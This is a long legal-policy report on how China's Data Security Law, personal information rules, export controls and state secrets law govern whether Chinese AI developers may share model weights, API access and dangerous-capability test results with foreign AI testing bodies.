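# Chinese law and the sharing of AI models and test results with foreign governments

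## What foreign governments would ask for and who in China decides

Several governments now run offices that test whether advanced AI models can do dangerous things, such as help a novice make a biological weapon or break into a protected computer network. The best known are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. The UK institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). These offices depend on developers' consent. CAISI issues no licences and cannot stop a release, and American companies let it test their models voluntarily, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI*. Chinese developers could in principle agree to something similar, but Chinese law on data,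 secrets and exports limits what they may give a foreign government, and they need official permission before sharing some material.

If a foreign testing body asked to examine a Chinese developer's AI model, the developer's lawyers would have to work out what the company may send and whose approval it needs. China has no rule written for government-to-government testing of AI models. It has no general AI law either, although the legislature put one on its work plans for 2025 and 2026. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes the existing framework as general statutes on cybersecurity, data and personal information, measures for particular technologies such as recommendation algorithms and chatbots, and a growing body of technical standards. The lawyers would have to apply these rules to a situation the drafters did not have in mind, and the answer would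 depend a good deal on what the foreign government wants.

### Weights, services and test records

A trained AI model is stored as a set of large files containing its weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with these files and enough computing hardware can run the model or alter it by training it further. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models. Others keep the weights on their own servers and offer access through an application programming interface (API), which lets users send questions over a network and get answers back without receiving the files.

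The legal difference between giving API access and handing over the weights is who has custody of the model. A developer that offers API access can log every question, limit the number of questions and close the account when the test ends. If it hands over a copy of the weights, it cannot take the copy back. Whoever holds the copy can duplicate it, train away its safeguards or pass it to someone else, and the developer may never find out. Hurel and colleagues therefore list model theft among seven security risks of outside testing.

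The line between using a service and receiving technology is not always sharp. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts testers' access into three levels. With black-box access, the tester sends questions and reads the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model rated each possible next word. White-box access lets the tester see all of the model's internal calculations and retrain it. A skilled analyst can infer a model's size and parts of its design even from log-probabilities, so a tester without access to the weights may still obtain proprietary knowledge. A developer can also let testers run some grey-box and white-box analyses through an interface without handing over the weights, an arrangement known as structured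 access. An export lawyer who reads "API access" in a letter therefore has to ask what the interface will return.

Evaluation data consists of the test questions, the model's answers, and the logs, scores and reports that a test produces. None of this would let anyone run the model, but a log from a hacking test might contain a working attack on real software. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls access to a developer's internal test results, source code and training data "outside-the-box" access, and describes it as currently very limited, even among Western companies.

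### The six requests

A foreign testing body could ask for six things, and Chinese law treats them differently enough that it helps to number them.

1. **API access to a released model.** The tester uses a service that is already open to the public, perhaps with higher usage limits or with some filters switched off.
2. **Published weights.** The tester downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own computers.
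3. **Access to an unreleased model kept on the developer's servers.** The tester examines the model before launch, and the weights stay in China.
4. **A copy of unreleased weights.** The developer sends the files themselves.
5. **Results and logs of Chinese dangerous-capability tests.** The tester receives records of work that a Chinese company or institute has already done.
6. **Test questions and methods.** The tester learns how Chinese evaluators measure a danger, with or without their results.

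Foreign governments hardly need to make Request 2. Many Chinese companies have published their weights to win users and developers abroad, as MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence* describes, and a government office can download the files like anyone else. This gives it white-box access, which is more than outside testers usually get from the closed American models. But the office can test the model only after release, too late to influence the decision to release it, and the download does not include the training data or the developer's own safety results.

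Western testing bodies are used to making request 3 at home. The UK's AI Security Institute says Anthropic and OpenAI have given it in-depth access, including non-public tools and details of their safeguards. The time allowed can be short. Charnock and colleagues report that the institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a Chinese developer had to wait longer than that for official approval, it might have to either delay its launch or turn the testers away, whatever the approving office eventually decided.

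A refusal would not show that Chinese law was the obstacle, though, because developers in friendly countries also refuse. In September 2026, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to submit a new model to the UK institute before release, while granting access to similar American organisations. Request 4 goes further still, since outside evaluators often get only black-box access.

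Some of the work covered by requests 5 and 6 is already public. In November 2025 the state academy CAICT reported on fifteen code-writing models from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Qwen, and rated two of them high risk. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its own models for self-replication and offensive hacking but has not released the results. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes both cases. Request 5 is meant for records like the unpublished DeepSeek tests. A Chinese official who wanted to keep hacking test methods secret could cite a US executive order of June 2026, which sets up a classified benchmark for the cyber abilities of advanced models. Asia Society attributes the secrecy to a worry that published thresholds would reveal too much about offensive and defensive operations.

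### The offices that can approve or block

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content, data exports and AI services offered to the public. A company that wants to launch a public chatbot must normally submit it to the CAC in a procedure called filing, which Asia Society describes as the main clearance mechanism for generative AI. The CAC has concentrated on politically sensitive output. Over the past two years or so, however, it and its subordinate bodies have also turned to AI-enabled cyberattacks and, in a 2025 framework, to loss of human control, according to Sheehan in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* The CAC also serves as the office of a Communist Party commission whose chair, Cai Qi, is Xi Jinping's chief of staff. This gives it political weight, but it has much less experience of dealing with foreign officials on technical questions.

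The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs export controls, so it is the natural office to consult on request 4 and possibly on request 3. The Ministry of Science and Technology works with MOFCOM on China's technology export catalogue, which lists civilian technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The science ministry also advises the top leadership on where AI is heading. Asia Society notes that bodies that rank above MOFCOM can step in on sensitive cases, and names the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency that also coordinates AI policy across the ministries.

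The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (the industry ministry) co-signs the CAC's AI regulations, and its research institutes and standards bodies do much of the technical work behind them. The Ministry of State Security is China's foreign intelligence service, and Sheehan notes that it also takes part in testing related to cyber vulnerabilities. It would obviously be interested in any log that showed a model finding flaws in software. The National Administration of State Secrets Protection (the secrecy administration) oversees the classification of official information. It matters mostly for requests 5 and 6, where the material may have come from a government office or been produced for one.

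A foreign government will probably not meet most of these people. The foreign ministry represents China in international AI talks and may lead the Chinese side in the AI dialogue that Beijing and Washington agreed to start in May 2026, but it cannot direct the CAC, the industry ministry or the security services. Asia Society finds that no Chinese body has both expertise in testing the most advanced models and authority across all these fields. The developer's lawyers would probably have to consult several agencies, because no single one could approve the sharing alone and any of them could block it.

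### Who does the testing, and for whom

The Chinese body whose name sounds most like a counterpart to CAISI is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in February 2025 around the Paris AI summit. Its website says it is "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with AI security institutes abroad (quoted in DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*). Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that it is a coalition of existing institutions and does not test models itself. Its leaders have credibly claimed government support, but the exact relationship is unclear. Sheehan, writing a year later, says it is not formally part of the government, though people told him that it sits under the NDRC. A letter to CnAISDA might open a conversation, but the association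 has no test results of its own to share.

Its members hold the test results. Of these members, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is the most clearly a state body. It is subordinate to the industry ministry, and DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2018) lists it among the technical organisations certified to take part in official cybersecurity reviews. According to *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024), CAICT has evaluated AI systems since 2018 and runs a test platform called Fangsheng.

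Shanghai AI Laboratory is harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues call it a nonprofit, Elmgren and Guest call it government-backed, and MERICS's *Profile* of the laboratory counts it among China's "New R&D Institutes", a group of state-backed research labs. These descriptions are compatible, but they do not settle its legal position. The laboratory has published much of what request 6 would cover, including SALAD-Bench, a set of test questions whose topics include biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, another government-backed institute with its own test platform, presents a further complication because the United States put it on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, in 2025.

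An organization's status matters because part of Chinese secrecy law applies to the work of public bodies. Besides state secrets, the law protects a lower category called work secrets, which covers official information whose disclosure would harm a public body's work. A report that CAICT wrote for its ministry could fall into that category. If a private developer got the same scores by running its own test, they would more likely raise questions of data law and trade secrets, unless the company had done the work for a government office or had been given official material for it. For Shanghai AI Laboratory, the answer may depend on who commissioned each test.

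### Which rules outrank which

The documents these offices issue differ in legal force. The *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (English text in China Daily, 2023) ranks the binding ones, putting laws above the State Council's regulations and those regulations above ministry rules. Standards and drafts rank below these.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Example | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
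| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Data Security Law | Overrides everything except the constitution |
| Administrative regulation | State Council, China's cabinet | Regulations on technology imports and exports | Binding; may not contradict a law |
| Departmental rule, often titled "measures" or "provisions" | A ministry or the CAC | Interim measures on generative AI services (2023) | Binding; needs a basis in a law or a State Council act |
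| Recommended standard (code GB/T) | National standards body | GB/T 45654-2025, on the security of generative AI services | Voluntary |
| Draft | Any of these bodies | Announcement No. 48 of October 2026, on AI technology exports | None until adopted |

Companies have practical reasons to follow voluntary standards. The Standardization Law, in AppInChina's translation, obliges companies to follow mandatory standards and only encourages them to adopt recommended (voluntary) ones. But according to Legal 500, regulators and companies widely use the recommended standards to judge compliance with the binding rules. The standard in the table names 31 categories of risk and explains how to carry out the assessments that the 2023 measures require, so a developer would be unwise to ignore it. Drafts matter too, because a company about to sign a two-year testing agreement will want to know what may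 be illegal in six months.

The ranking of Chinese legal rules gives a developer some protection on paper. Under Article 91 of the Legislation Law, a ministry may not reduce companies' rights or add to their duties unless a law or an act of the State Council provides grounds. A CAC measure that forbade all foreign testing would need such grounds. How much protection this gives depends on how broadly the higher rules are worded.

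The same law sets out how to resolve conflicts between rules. Among rules from the same authority, a special provision prevails over a general one and a new provision over an old one. Rules from different ministries have equal rank, so if the CAC's rules conflicted with MOFCOM's, the State Council would decide. Under Article 92, when a matter falls within the powers of several departments, they must either issue a joint rule or ask the State Council for a regulation. Foreign testing of AI models is plainly such a matter, so if Beijing ever writes a rule for it, the rule would probably take one of those two forms.

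Until then, much of the uncertainty lies in the laws themselves. The Supreme People's Court issues interpretations that bind the courts, but interpretations by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress have the same authority as a law. The State Council, the supreme court and a handful of other public bodies may ask the committee for an interpretation. Companies are not among them, so in practice a developer that receives a request from a foreign government will have to rely largely on what the regulator tells it.

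## The Data Security Law's approval rule for foreign authorities

China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, is a general law on how organisations may collect, store, use and pass on data. Most of it concerns handling inside China, but Article 36 deals with foreign authorities, and a developer's lawyers would probably turn to it first. Under Article 36, China's "competent authorities" handle requests for data from foreign judicial and law enforcement bodies, following a treaty if there is one and otherwise the principle of equality and reciprocity. The article also forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored in the country to "any overseas judicial or law enforcement body" without those authorities' approval (National People's Congress, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021, English text).

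Lawyers call this kind of rule a blocking statute because it stops a company from cooperating with a foreign authority until the company's own government agrees. Whether it applies to an office that only tests AI models depends on what "law enforcement" means, because the rule is broad in almost every other respect.

### What counts as giving data to a foreign authority

Article 3 of the law defines data as any record of information, electronic or not, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2021). This covers a model's weights, which are files of numbers, as well as test logs, tables of scores and lists of test questions. The approval rule, in Article 36, has no sensitivity threshold. Gibson Dunn (2021), an American law firm, read it as applying to data on any subject, as did Jones Day in *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of All Data*. A developer needs approval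 to send a foreign law enforcement body a log of conversations, whether they are about cooking or nerve agents.

The article applies only to data stored in China. Zhou, Li and Chen (2021), in *How would the Data Security Law Impact Cross-Border Compliance Investigations and Litigations?*, concluded that it does not apply to data that a company generates in China but collects and stores directly on servers abroad. This could matter for API access (request 1). If a developer serves foreign customers from a data centre in Singapore, the model produces and logs its answers to a tester there. It is less clear whether the article covers answers that a model running in China generates on the spot, because, as Gibson Dunn pointed out, the law does not explain when data is "stored" in China.

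Zhou and colleagues read the law as requiring a Chinese company to get approval before giving a foreign enforcement agency data, even if the company has already transferred that data abroad. If a foreign subsidiary hands over the data instead, the Chinese company's liability may depend on whether it controlled the data, knew about the handover or agreed to it. For example, a developer whose engineers in Hangzhou prepared the test logs would struggle to claim that its Singapore office acted alone in handing them over.

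The article also covers data that no foreign authority has requested. The first draft of the law, from July 2020, applied where foreign law enforcement bodies "need to consult" data in China, according to DigiChina's *Translation* (2020). The second draft, from April 2021, added judicial bodies but still required a foreign request, according to Zhou and colleagues. The final text dropped that condition from the ban, and they conclude that a company also needs approval when it volunteers data. AI testing mostly works by invitation and consent, so developers could otherwise have argued that they needed no approval because they had received no formal demand.

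Article 36 probably does not cover publication. Article 3 lists "provision" and "disclosure" as separate ways of handling data, and Article 36 restricts only provision to certain recipients. A developer that publishes its weights has not obviously provided them to a foreign authority, even if foreign officials download them. Request 2 therefore raises little difficulty under this article. Other rules still apply to publication. The industry ministry's trial measures on data security, *工业和信息化领域数据安全管理办法（试行）* (2023), require companies in its field to consider the effects on national security and the public interest before making data public, and forbid publication if those effects would be major.

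### An approval without a named approver

The Data Security Law does not name the authority that a developer would ask for approval, set out a procedure or give a deadline. Lawyers initially expected the government to fill these gaps with implementing rules. Five years later, Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) still wrote in *China Trends and Developments* that the approving regulator "has not been clearly identified". They infer from sector-specific rules that the process will involve the sector's regulator, the Ministry of Justice, the CAC or some combination of them.

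For AI developers, the most useful of these sector rules is Article 21 of the industry ministry's measures. It requires companies in the ministry's field to get its approval before they give data stored in China to foreign enforcement bodies for industry, telecommunications or radio. The field includes software and information technology companies, so it would cover most AI developers. But a foreign AI testing office may not count as one of these enforcement bodies, and if it does not, the measures do not specify whose approval is needed.

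The Ministry of Justice has recently become more visible in such disputes. On 15 May 2026 it declared an EU investigation of the Chinese company Nuctech to be an improper exercise of jurisdiction outside the EU's borders (Mei, 2026, *China's Countering Improper Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulation Blocked EU's Extraterritorial Data Acquisition*). The ministry acted under a State Council regulation that had been in force for barely five weeks. That regulation is separate from the Data Security Law, but a developer that received a compulsory request from a foreign government would now have good reason to consult the justice ministry as well as its usual regulator.

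There is little guidance on what an application should contain. Zhou and colleagues advised companies to remove sensitive material, limit the data to what they could justify as necessary, and assess whether the transfer could harm national security, the public interest or other people. Jones Day expected the authorities to consider how the requesting country had treated Chinese requests, because Article 36 refers to reciprocity. An official reviewing an application to send test logs to the US government might therefore ask whether American companies would be allowed to answer a similar request from the Chinese government.

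The lack of a deadline could be as serious a problem as the lack of a named approver, because a company can plan a launch around a six-week review but not one of unknown length.

### Penalties for companies and their staff

Article 48 of the Data Security Law (*中华人民共和国数据安全法*, National People's Congress, 2021) sets the penalties for giving data to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without approval. The regulator issues a warning and may fine the company between 100,000 and 1 million yuan. It may also fine the managers and other staff directly responsible between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan each. If the consequences are serious, the company's fine rises to between 1 million and 5 million yuan and the individual fines to between 50,000 and 500,000 yuan, and the regulator can also suspend the business or revoke its licence.

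Even the highest of these fines, worth about $780,000 in 2021, would not trouble a large technology company, but losing a licence would, and fines on individuals might. Zhou and colleagues think that the individuals fined could include the IT manager, the head of legal affairs and any senior executive who made the final decision. The person who advises the company that a transfer is lawful may therefore be fined if the regulator disagrees.

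The penalties grew as the law went through the legislature. According to Zhou and colleagues, the first draft set no penalty for this offence, and the second capped the company's fine at 1 million yuan. They contrast the final version with a 2018 law on international criminal assistance, which forbids people in China to give evidence to foreign countries in criminal matters without consent but sets no penalties. Enforcement of that law depended largely on companies coming forward themselves.

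There is some evidence that Chinese regulators took the sharing of data with foreign authorities seriously even before the law took effect. In July 2021, the CAC and other agencies opened a data security investigation into a major Chinese technology company. Jones Day reports that the investigation concerned, among other things, data the company had given to foreign authorities. The agencies ordered the company's apps off Chinese app stores during the investigation.

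The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, has a similar rule. Its Article 41, which Prighter's *Article 41* reproduces in English, forbids companies to give personal information stored in China to foreign judicial or law enforcement agencies without approval, and it also doesn't name the approving authority. The possible fines are larger, however. For severe violations, the law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or five per cent of the previous year's revenue, the same ceilings as in the draft that Gibson Dunn analysed in June 2021. Test logs that contain real users' conversations therefore expose a developer to much larger penalties than logs that its own staff wrote.

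### Is a testing office a "law enforcement" body?

Article 36's term for a law enforcement body, *zhifa jigou*, covers more than the police and prosecutors that the English phrase suggests. The industry ministry's measures use it for foreign regulators of telecommunications and radio. Zhou and colleagues think that, read literally, Article 36 could cover any executive agency of the US government, such as the Department of Justice or the Securities and Exchange Commission. Gibson Dunn also expected the article to reach civil regulators, and warned that it might create another obstacle to American inspections of Chinese companies' audits. CAISI is neither a police force nor a prosecutor, but that alone does not rule out Article 36.

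All of these examples, however, are enforcement bodies. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for instance, can investigate and penalise a company. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute work by consent and cannot punish a developer that refuses a test. The disputes over American audit inspections and the JD.com ruling do not settle whether the approval rule covers such institutes, because they concerned regulators that wanted company records.

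The law's wording gives some support to a narrow reading of Article 36, which names only judicial and law enforcement bodies. The legislature used general language when it wanted to cover every foreign recipient, as in Article 46, which punishes companies that unlawfully provide important data "abroad", whoever receives it. If Article 36 covered every government office, the words "judicial" and "law enforcement" would have no function, and a Chinese manufacturer would need Beijing's approval before sending a document to a foreign patent office. Yin and colleagues describe the ban as covering data given to foreign governments or courts "in connection with law enforcement or judicial proceedings". A voluntary safety test falls outside that description because it involves no such proceeding.

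The case for reading Article 36 broadly is stronger because the data might be passed on to other officials. CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which also keeps the Entity List of blacklisted organisations. A log showing that a Chinese model was good at finding software flaws would interest the officials who decide which companies to add. Zhou and colleagues advise companies to look for any sign that a foreign enforcement agency will become involved, and to get approval before it receives the data. A testing office with no enforcement powers could trigger Article 36 by sharing a report with colleagues who have them.

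A written promise not to pass the data on would help, but probably not enough, because an American agency could hardly promise to ignore a court order or a demand from Congress. Sending the data to a private evaluator under contract for CAISI would raise much the same problem. Jones Day found it unclear whether the article covers a transfer to a private party who will use the data in a matter before a foreign authority, and the evaluator's position would be similar.

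The EU AI Office is a much clearer case, because almost any reading of "law enforcement" would cover its powers. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission, acting through this office, demand information from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models and fine developers that refuse. A Chinese developer that offers its models in Europe could be fined there for refusing access and in China for granting it without approval. The Nuctech notice suggests that Beijing is prepared to tell a company to refuse the EU's demand.

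The narrow reading fits the text better for CAISI and the UK institute. It may not help a developer much in practice, because neither the legislature nor a regulator has defined the term, and the developer would be relying on its own interpretation in any dispute with the office that issues its permits. A cautious general counsel would ask for approval anyway or advise the company to decline the test. A foreign testing body therefore has a better chance of getting data from a Chinese developer if it has less power over developers. A government that gave its institute the power to compel tests would clearly bring it under Article 36.

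### Export rules that apply to any recipient

Even if a regulator confirmed that CAISI was not a law enforcement body, the developer would still have to comply with China's rules on sending data abroad, which apply to a foreign university or customer as much as to a government. These rules cover less data than Article 36 does. In April 2025 the CAC stressed that they do not apply to all data, according to Global Times' *Cyber agency clarifies outbound data transfer regulation* (2025). They mainly cover personal information and what Chinese law calls important data.

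Article 21 of the Data Security Law requires the government to grade data by its importance and by the harm that would follow if someone leaked, altered or misused it. The State Council's regulations on network data, in force since January 2025, define important data as data whose leak, alteration or misuse may directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health. *Regulation on Network Data Security Management* (Sabio, 2024) gives the full text in English. Under Article 21, the grade above important data is core data, which bears on national security, the sectors on which the whole economy depends, major public interests or the essentials of people's daily lives.

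The definitions of important data and core data overlap, and the industry ministry's measures distinguish them mainly by how serious the effect of a leak would be. Data is important if a leak would affect fields related to national security, which under the measures include artificial intelligence and biology. It is core if the effect would be serious. A company that wants to pass core data to another organisation must send the plan through its local regulator to the ministry for review, even when the recipient is in China.

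A company that wants to send important data abroad must pass a security assessment by the CAC. If it sends the data without one, Article 46 allows the same range of ordinary fines as Article 48, but in serious cases the company can be fined up to 10 million yuan and each responsible person up to 1 million. (DigiChina's English version runs the ordinary and serious cases together, so the Chinese text is a safer source for the figures.) A violation of the core data rules that endangers national sovereignty, security or development interests carries a fine of 2 million to 10 million yuan and may lead to prosecution.

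It is hard to tell whether a given file is important data. Regulators are supposed to publish catalogues, but Yin and colleagues call these "spotty". There is no single national list, so companies have to check sector rules, technical standards and the lists of individual free trade zones. The CAC made this easier in March 2024. Under its provisions, a company does not have to apply for an assessment of important data unless a regulator has told it that the data is important or has announced this publicly (set out in English in Hao 2024, *Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows*). The 2025 regulations repeat the exemption.

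This exemption could cover a developer's test logs, since a regulator may never have considered them. But the same provisions require companies to identify important data and declare it to the authorities, so a developer that did not declare an obviously dangerous file could not count on the exemption. Yin and colleagues also warn that regulators are very likely to treat data on high technology with national security relevance as important data, if they do not classify it as a state secret.

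The city of Beijing has published one of the few lists that mention AI directly. Companies in its free trade zone must get a CAC assessment before exporting data on the list and may export other data without one. The 2025 edition, the Beijing Municipal Government's *数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025 版）*, has a chapter on AI training data. It classifies "high-value sensitive data" from research and development as important if the data bears on the industry's competitiveness, and gives algorithm source code, foundation-model data and test data as examples. A note at the end limits the chapter to data used to train models, so the list does not decide the status of evaluation data. Without the note, the wording could cover unreleased weights and the results of dangerous-capability tests. The list is still a fair sign of what officials consider valuable. Models trained on important data are a separate matter,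 better discussed with the draft export controls of October 2026.

The March 2024 provisions removed much of the uncertainty about personal information by setting numerical thresholds. The procedure depends on how many people's data a company has sent abroad since 1 January of the current year and on whether the information is sensitive. Sensitive information includes medical records, financial accounts, religious belief and a person's movements.

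| People affected since 1 January | Ordinary personal information | Sensitive personal information |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10,000 | No export procedure | Standard contract or certification |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | No export procedure | CAC assessment |
| 100,000 to 1 million | Standard contract or certification | CAC assessment |
| 1 million or more | CAC assessment | CAC assessment |

Operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power grids or telecommunications networks, need an assessment to send any personal information abroad unless an exemption applies. A few everyday purposes are exempt, such as booking a flight for a customer. Data from "academic cooperation" also needs no export procedure if it contains no personal information or important data. A joint research project on AI safety might qualify, but the exemption covers only the export procedures, so the Chinese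 side would still need approval under Article 36 if one of the partners were a foreign enforcement body.

The 2025 regulations also require a company to assess the recipient's integrity, and whether the contract can effectively bind the recipient, before handing over important data. After the CAC has cleared a transfer, the company may not go beyond the purpose, scope and scale it declared. If the log went to London for a study of biological risks, the developer could not later send more of the same material for a study of hacking without going back to the CAC. The regulations contain no procedure for requests from foreign enforcement authorities. They do allow a treaty or other international agreement to set its own conditions for sending personal information abroad, so two governments could agree to replace the standard procedures for at least this kind of data.

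Article 25 of the Data Security Law applies the export control rules to data that is itself a controlled item. The Beijing list likewise leaves technical data on controlled items to the Export Control Law. If China requires an export licence for a piece of chemical equipment, for example, the instructions for building it may require one too. MOFCOM would decide whether they do, and clearance from the CAC would not replace that decision.

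### Working through a log of 5,000 test conversations

In a hypothetical case, a developer in Hangzhou has tested an unreleased model, and a foreign testing body asks for the log (request 5). The log contains 5,000 conversations, all stored on servers in China. The developer's staff wrote 3,500 of them on everyday subjects. Another 1,000 come from real users of an earlier model, and 200 of those mention an illness or a bank account. The last 500 ask for help with chemical or biological weapons. The model refused in 450 of these and gave technical details in the other 50.

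| Part of the log | Rules for any foreign recipient | Added if the recipient is a law enforcement body |
|---|---|---|
| 3,500 everyday conversations | Normally none | Approval under Article 36 |
| 800 user conversations with ordinary personal information | No export procedure if the yearly total stays below 100,000 people | Approval under Article 36 and its twin, Article 41 |
| 200 user conversations with sensitive information | Standard contract or certification; CAC assessment if the yearly total reaches 10,000 people | Approval under both articles |
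| 450 refusals on weapons | Probably none, unless the questions themselves contain dangerous details | Approval under Article 36 |
| 50 answers with technical details | Possible CAC assessment as important data; possible export licence | Approval under Article 36 |

Whether the developer needs approval to share the everyday conversations depends on the recipient. It could send them to a foreign university without any of these procedures. It would need approval to send them to the EU AI Office, and would first have to identify which authority could give it. It would probably be entitled to send them to CAISI or the UK institute, but would probably ask for approval first.

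The thousand real users are far below the threshold for ordinary personal information, but the thresholds apply to everything the company has sent abroad that year, so a developer with a large overseas business may have reached them already. The 200 sensitive conversations need a standard contract or certification even if the company exports no others. The standard contract follows a government template, and Yin and colleagues note that it obliges the foreign recipient to report data breaches. The US Department of Commerce seems unlikely to sign one. Xinhua's *China improves regulations on personal information outbound transfer* (2025) reported that rules issued in October 2025 require a company seeking certification to first notify the people concerned, obtain their separate consent and assess the effects on their privacy.

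The simplest solution is to remove any information that could identify the users. Gibson Dunn notes that the draft Personal Information Protection Law excluded anonymised information from its definition of personal information. The developer's staff could rewrite the thousand conversations, replacing the users with invented people, though this would make them somewhat less realistic. Deleting only the names would not be enough if the details of someone's illness, employer and home town could still identify them.

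Nothing similar works for the 50 answers with technical details. If they explain how to make a dangerous pathogen, releasing them could directly endanger public health, which is part of the definition of important data. The March 2024 exemption might apply if no regulator had ever classified such logs, but the developer would be foolish to rely on it without declaring the file. If an answer also contains technical data on controlled chemicals or equipment, the developer may need an export licence. An answer that only repeats a textbook probably would not need one, so a specialist would have to check all 50 against the control lists.

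The developer might keep the log and send only a page of results, giving the count of 450 refusals out of 500 and a short description of the failures. The page would contain no personal information and would be much less likely to count as important data. It would still be a record of information stored in China, so Article 36 would apply if the recipient were a law enforcement body. Gibson Dunn raised the related question of whether the article covers work that is only based on data stored in China, such as an accountant's or lawyer's report, and found no answer in the law. A foreign testing body that received the page would have to trust the developer's numbers, since it could not read the answers behind them.

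## State secrets, work secrets and espionage law

The Hangzhou developer's page of results would raise few problems under data law unless a foreign enforcement body received it. Whether secrecy law restricts the page depends instead on what the results reveal and for whom the developer ran the test, and one page can reveal as much as a log of 5,000 conversations. A mistake about secrecy can also lead to a criminal case.

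The main statute is the State Secrets Law, which the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress revised in February 2024, effective 1 May. The State Council's revised implementing regulations took effect that September, and the secrecy administration issued new rules on classification, the *国家秘密定密管理规定* (2025). The Counter-Espionage Law, revised in 2023, also covers unclassified material.

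### What can be a state secret

Article 2 of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, 2024) defines a state secret as a matter with "a vital bearing on national security and interests". Officials must have identified it through a legal procedure, and only a limited number of people may know it for a given period. Article 13 lists the fields that such matters come from, including defence, diplomacy, the economy, criminal investigation, and science and technology, and the secrecy administration can add others. This definition is broad, and WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) notes that the 2024 revision kept it.

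State secrets are classified as top secret, secret or confidential, depending on whether a leak would do extremely serious harm, serious harm or harm to national security and interests. They normally stay classified for at most 30, 20 and 10 years respectively. Even a test result classified as confidential could therefore stay secret long after everyone had stopped using the AI model.

In practice, officials use lists to decide what is secret. The secrecy administration draws up these lists, alone or with the ministry responsible for a field. Each list gives the name of every item, its classification level, its maximum period of secrecy and who may read it. Under the 2025 rules, officials need only circulate a list among those it concerns, and they must classify the list itself if its contents are secret. A private developer may therefore be unable to check whether a list covers the results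 of a hacking test.

The most relevant public guidance is the *科学技术保密规定* (2015), the rules on science and technology secrets issued by the science ministry and the secrecy administration. Scientific or technical information that bears on national security and interests qualifies if a leak could do any of the following:

- weaken national defence or public security;
- reduce China's international competitiveness in science and technology;
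- hold back the long-term development of the economy and society;
- damage the country's reputation, rights or foreign relations.

A log showing how to break into a power grid could meet the first test, and an unreleased model well ahead of its rivals could arguably meet the second. The reputational test is more of a problem for safety work, because a report that a leading Chinese model readily helps with biological weapons would embarrass the country even if it contained no dangerous details.

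The 2015 rules also list the core information that classification is meant to protect, including key know-how, "parameters" and processes. Engineers use the same Chinese word, *canshu*, for the numbers in a model's weights. The drafters presumably had industrial settings in mind, but an official who wanted to classify a set of weights would need only a slightly broader reading of the text.

The 2015 rules exclude from classification anything already public in China or abroad, and anything whose circulation officials cannot effectively control. They also discourage using the top secret level for science and technology. The 2025 rules forbid officials from classifying trade secrets, private personal information or anything already lawfully made public. Published weights (request 2) and published test questions (part of request 6) should therefore be safe to share under these rules.

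The exclusion of trade secrets gives private developers limited protection. Every unreleased model is a trade secret in the ordinary sense, and some might also meet the competitiveness test. The rules do not explain how to classify information that fits both descriptions, so the exclusion helps a company only after an official agrees that its information is merely commercial.

### Who classifies, and when

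Central and provincial government bodies can classify information at all three levels, and city-level bodies at the lower two. They can delegate this power to other organisations, including contractors doing classified work for them. An organisation without this power can apply for it if it regularly produces secrets, which the 2025 rules define as an average of at least six new ones a year over three years. The head of each organisation, or someone the head appoints, approves its classification decisions.

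An ordinary AI company has no power to classify its own results, but it has to recognise which ones ought to be secret before any official has seen them. Under the 2015 rules, an organisation that produces something that ought to be a science and technology secret must first protect it, then ask a body with the necessary power to classify it. If the organisation has no parent body and no ministry in charge of its field, it applies to the provincial science department.

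The implementing regulations have a procedure for doubtful cases. If a matter seems to meet the law's definition but is not on any list, the organisation proposes a classification level, protects the material and reports it within 10 working days. The secrecy administration, or its provincial office for less sensitive cases, has another 10 working days to decide. The whole process can take about a month, which is much better than the open-ended wait under the Data Security Law's approval rule but still too long for a pre-release test that lasts only a few days.

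It is also doubtful whether a private developer can use the procedure. The regulations open it to state bodies and to "units" that deal with state secrets, and a company that has never done classified work is not obviously one of these. Its lawyers could still write to the provincial secrecy office, but the office would have no clear duty to answer within 10 days.

Officials may also decide whether material was a state secret after it has been shared. Under Article 53 of the State Secrets Law, investigators in a suspected leak can ask the secrecy administration whether the material was a state secret and at what level. The implementing regulations require it to follow the law and the secrecy lists, and to answer within 30 days, extendable by another 30. An engineer who sent an unmarked file to London might first learn the file's status from this ruling. The engineer could argue that Article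 2 requires a state secret to have gone through a legal procedure, but would have to make that argument to investigators.

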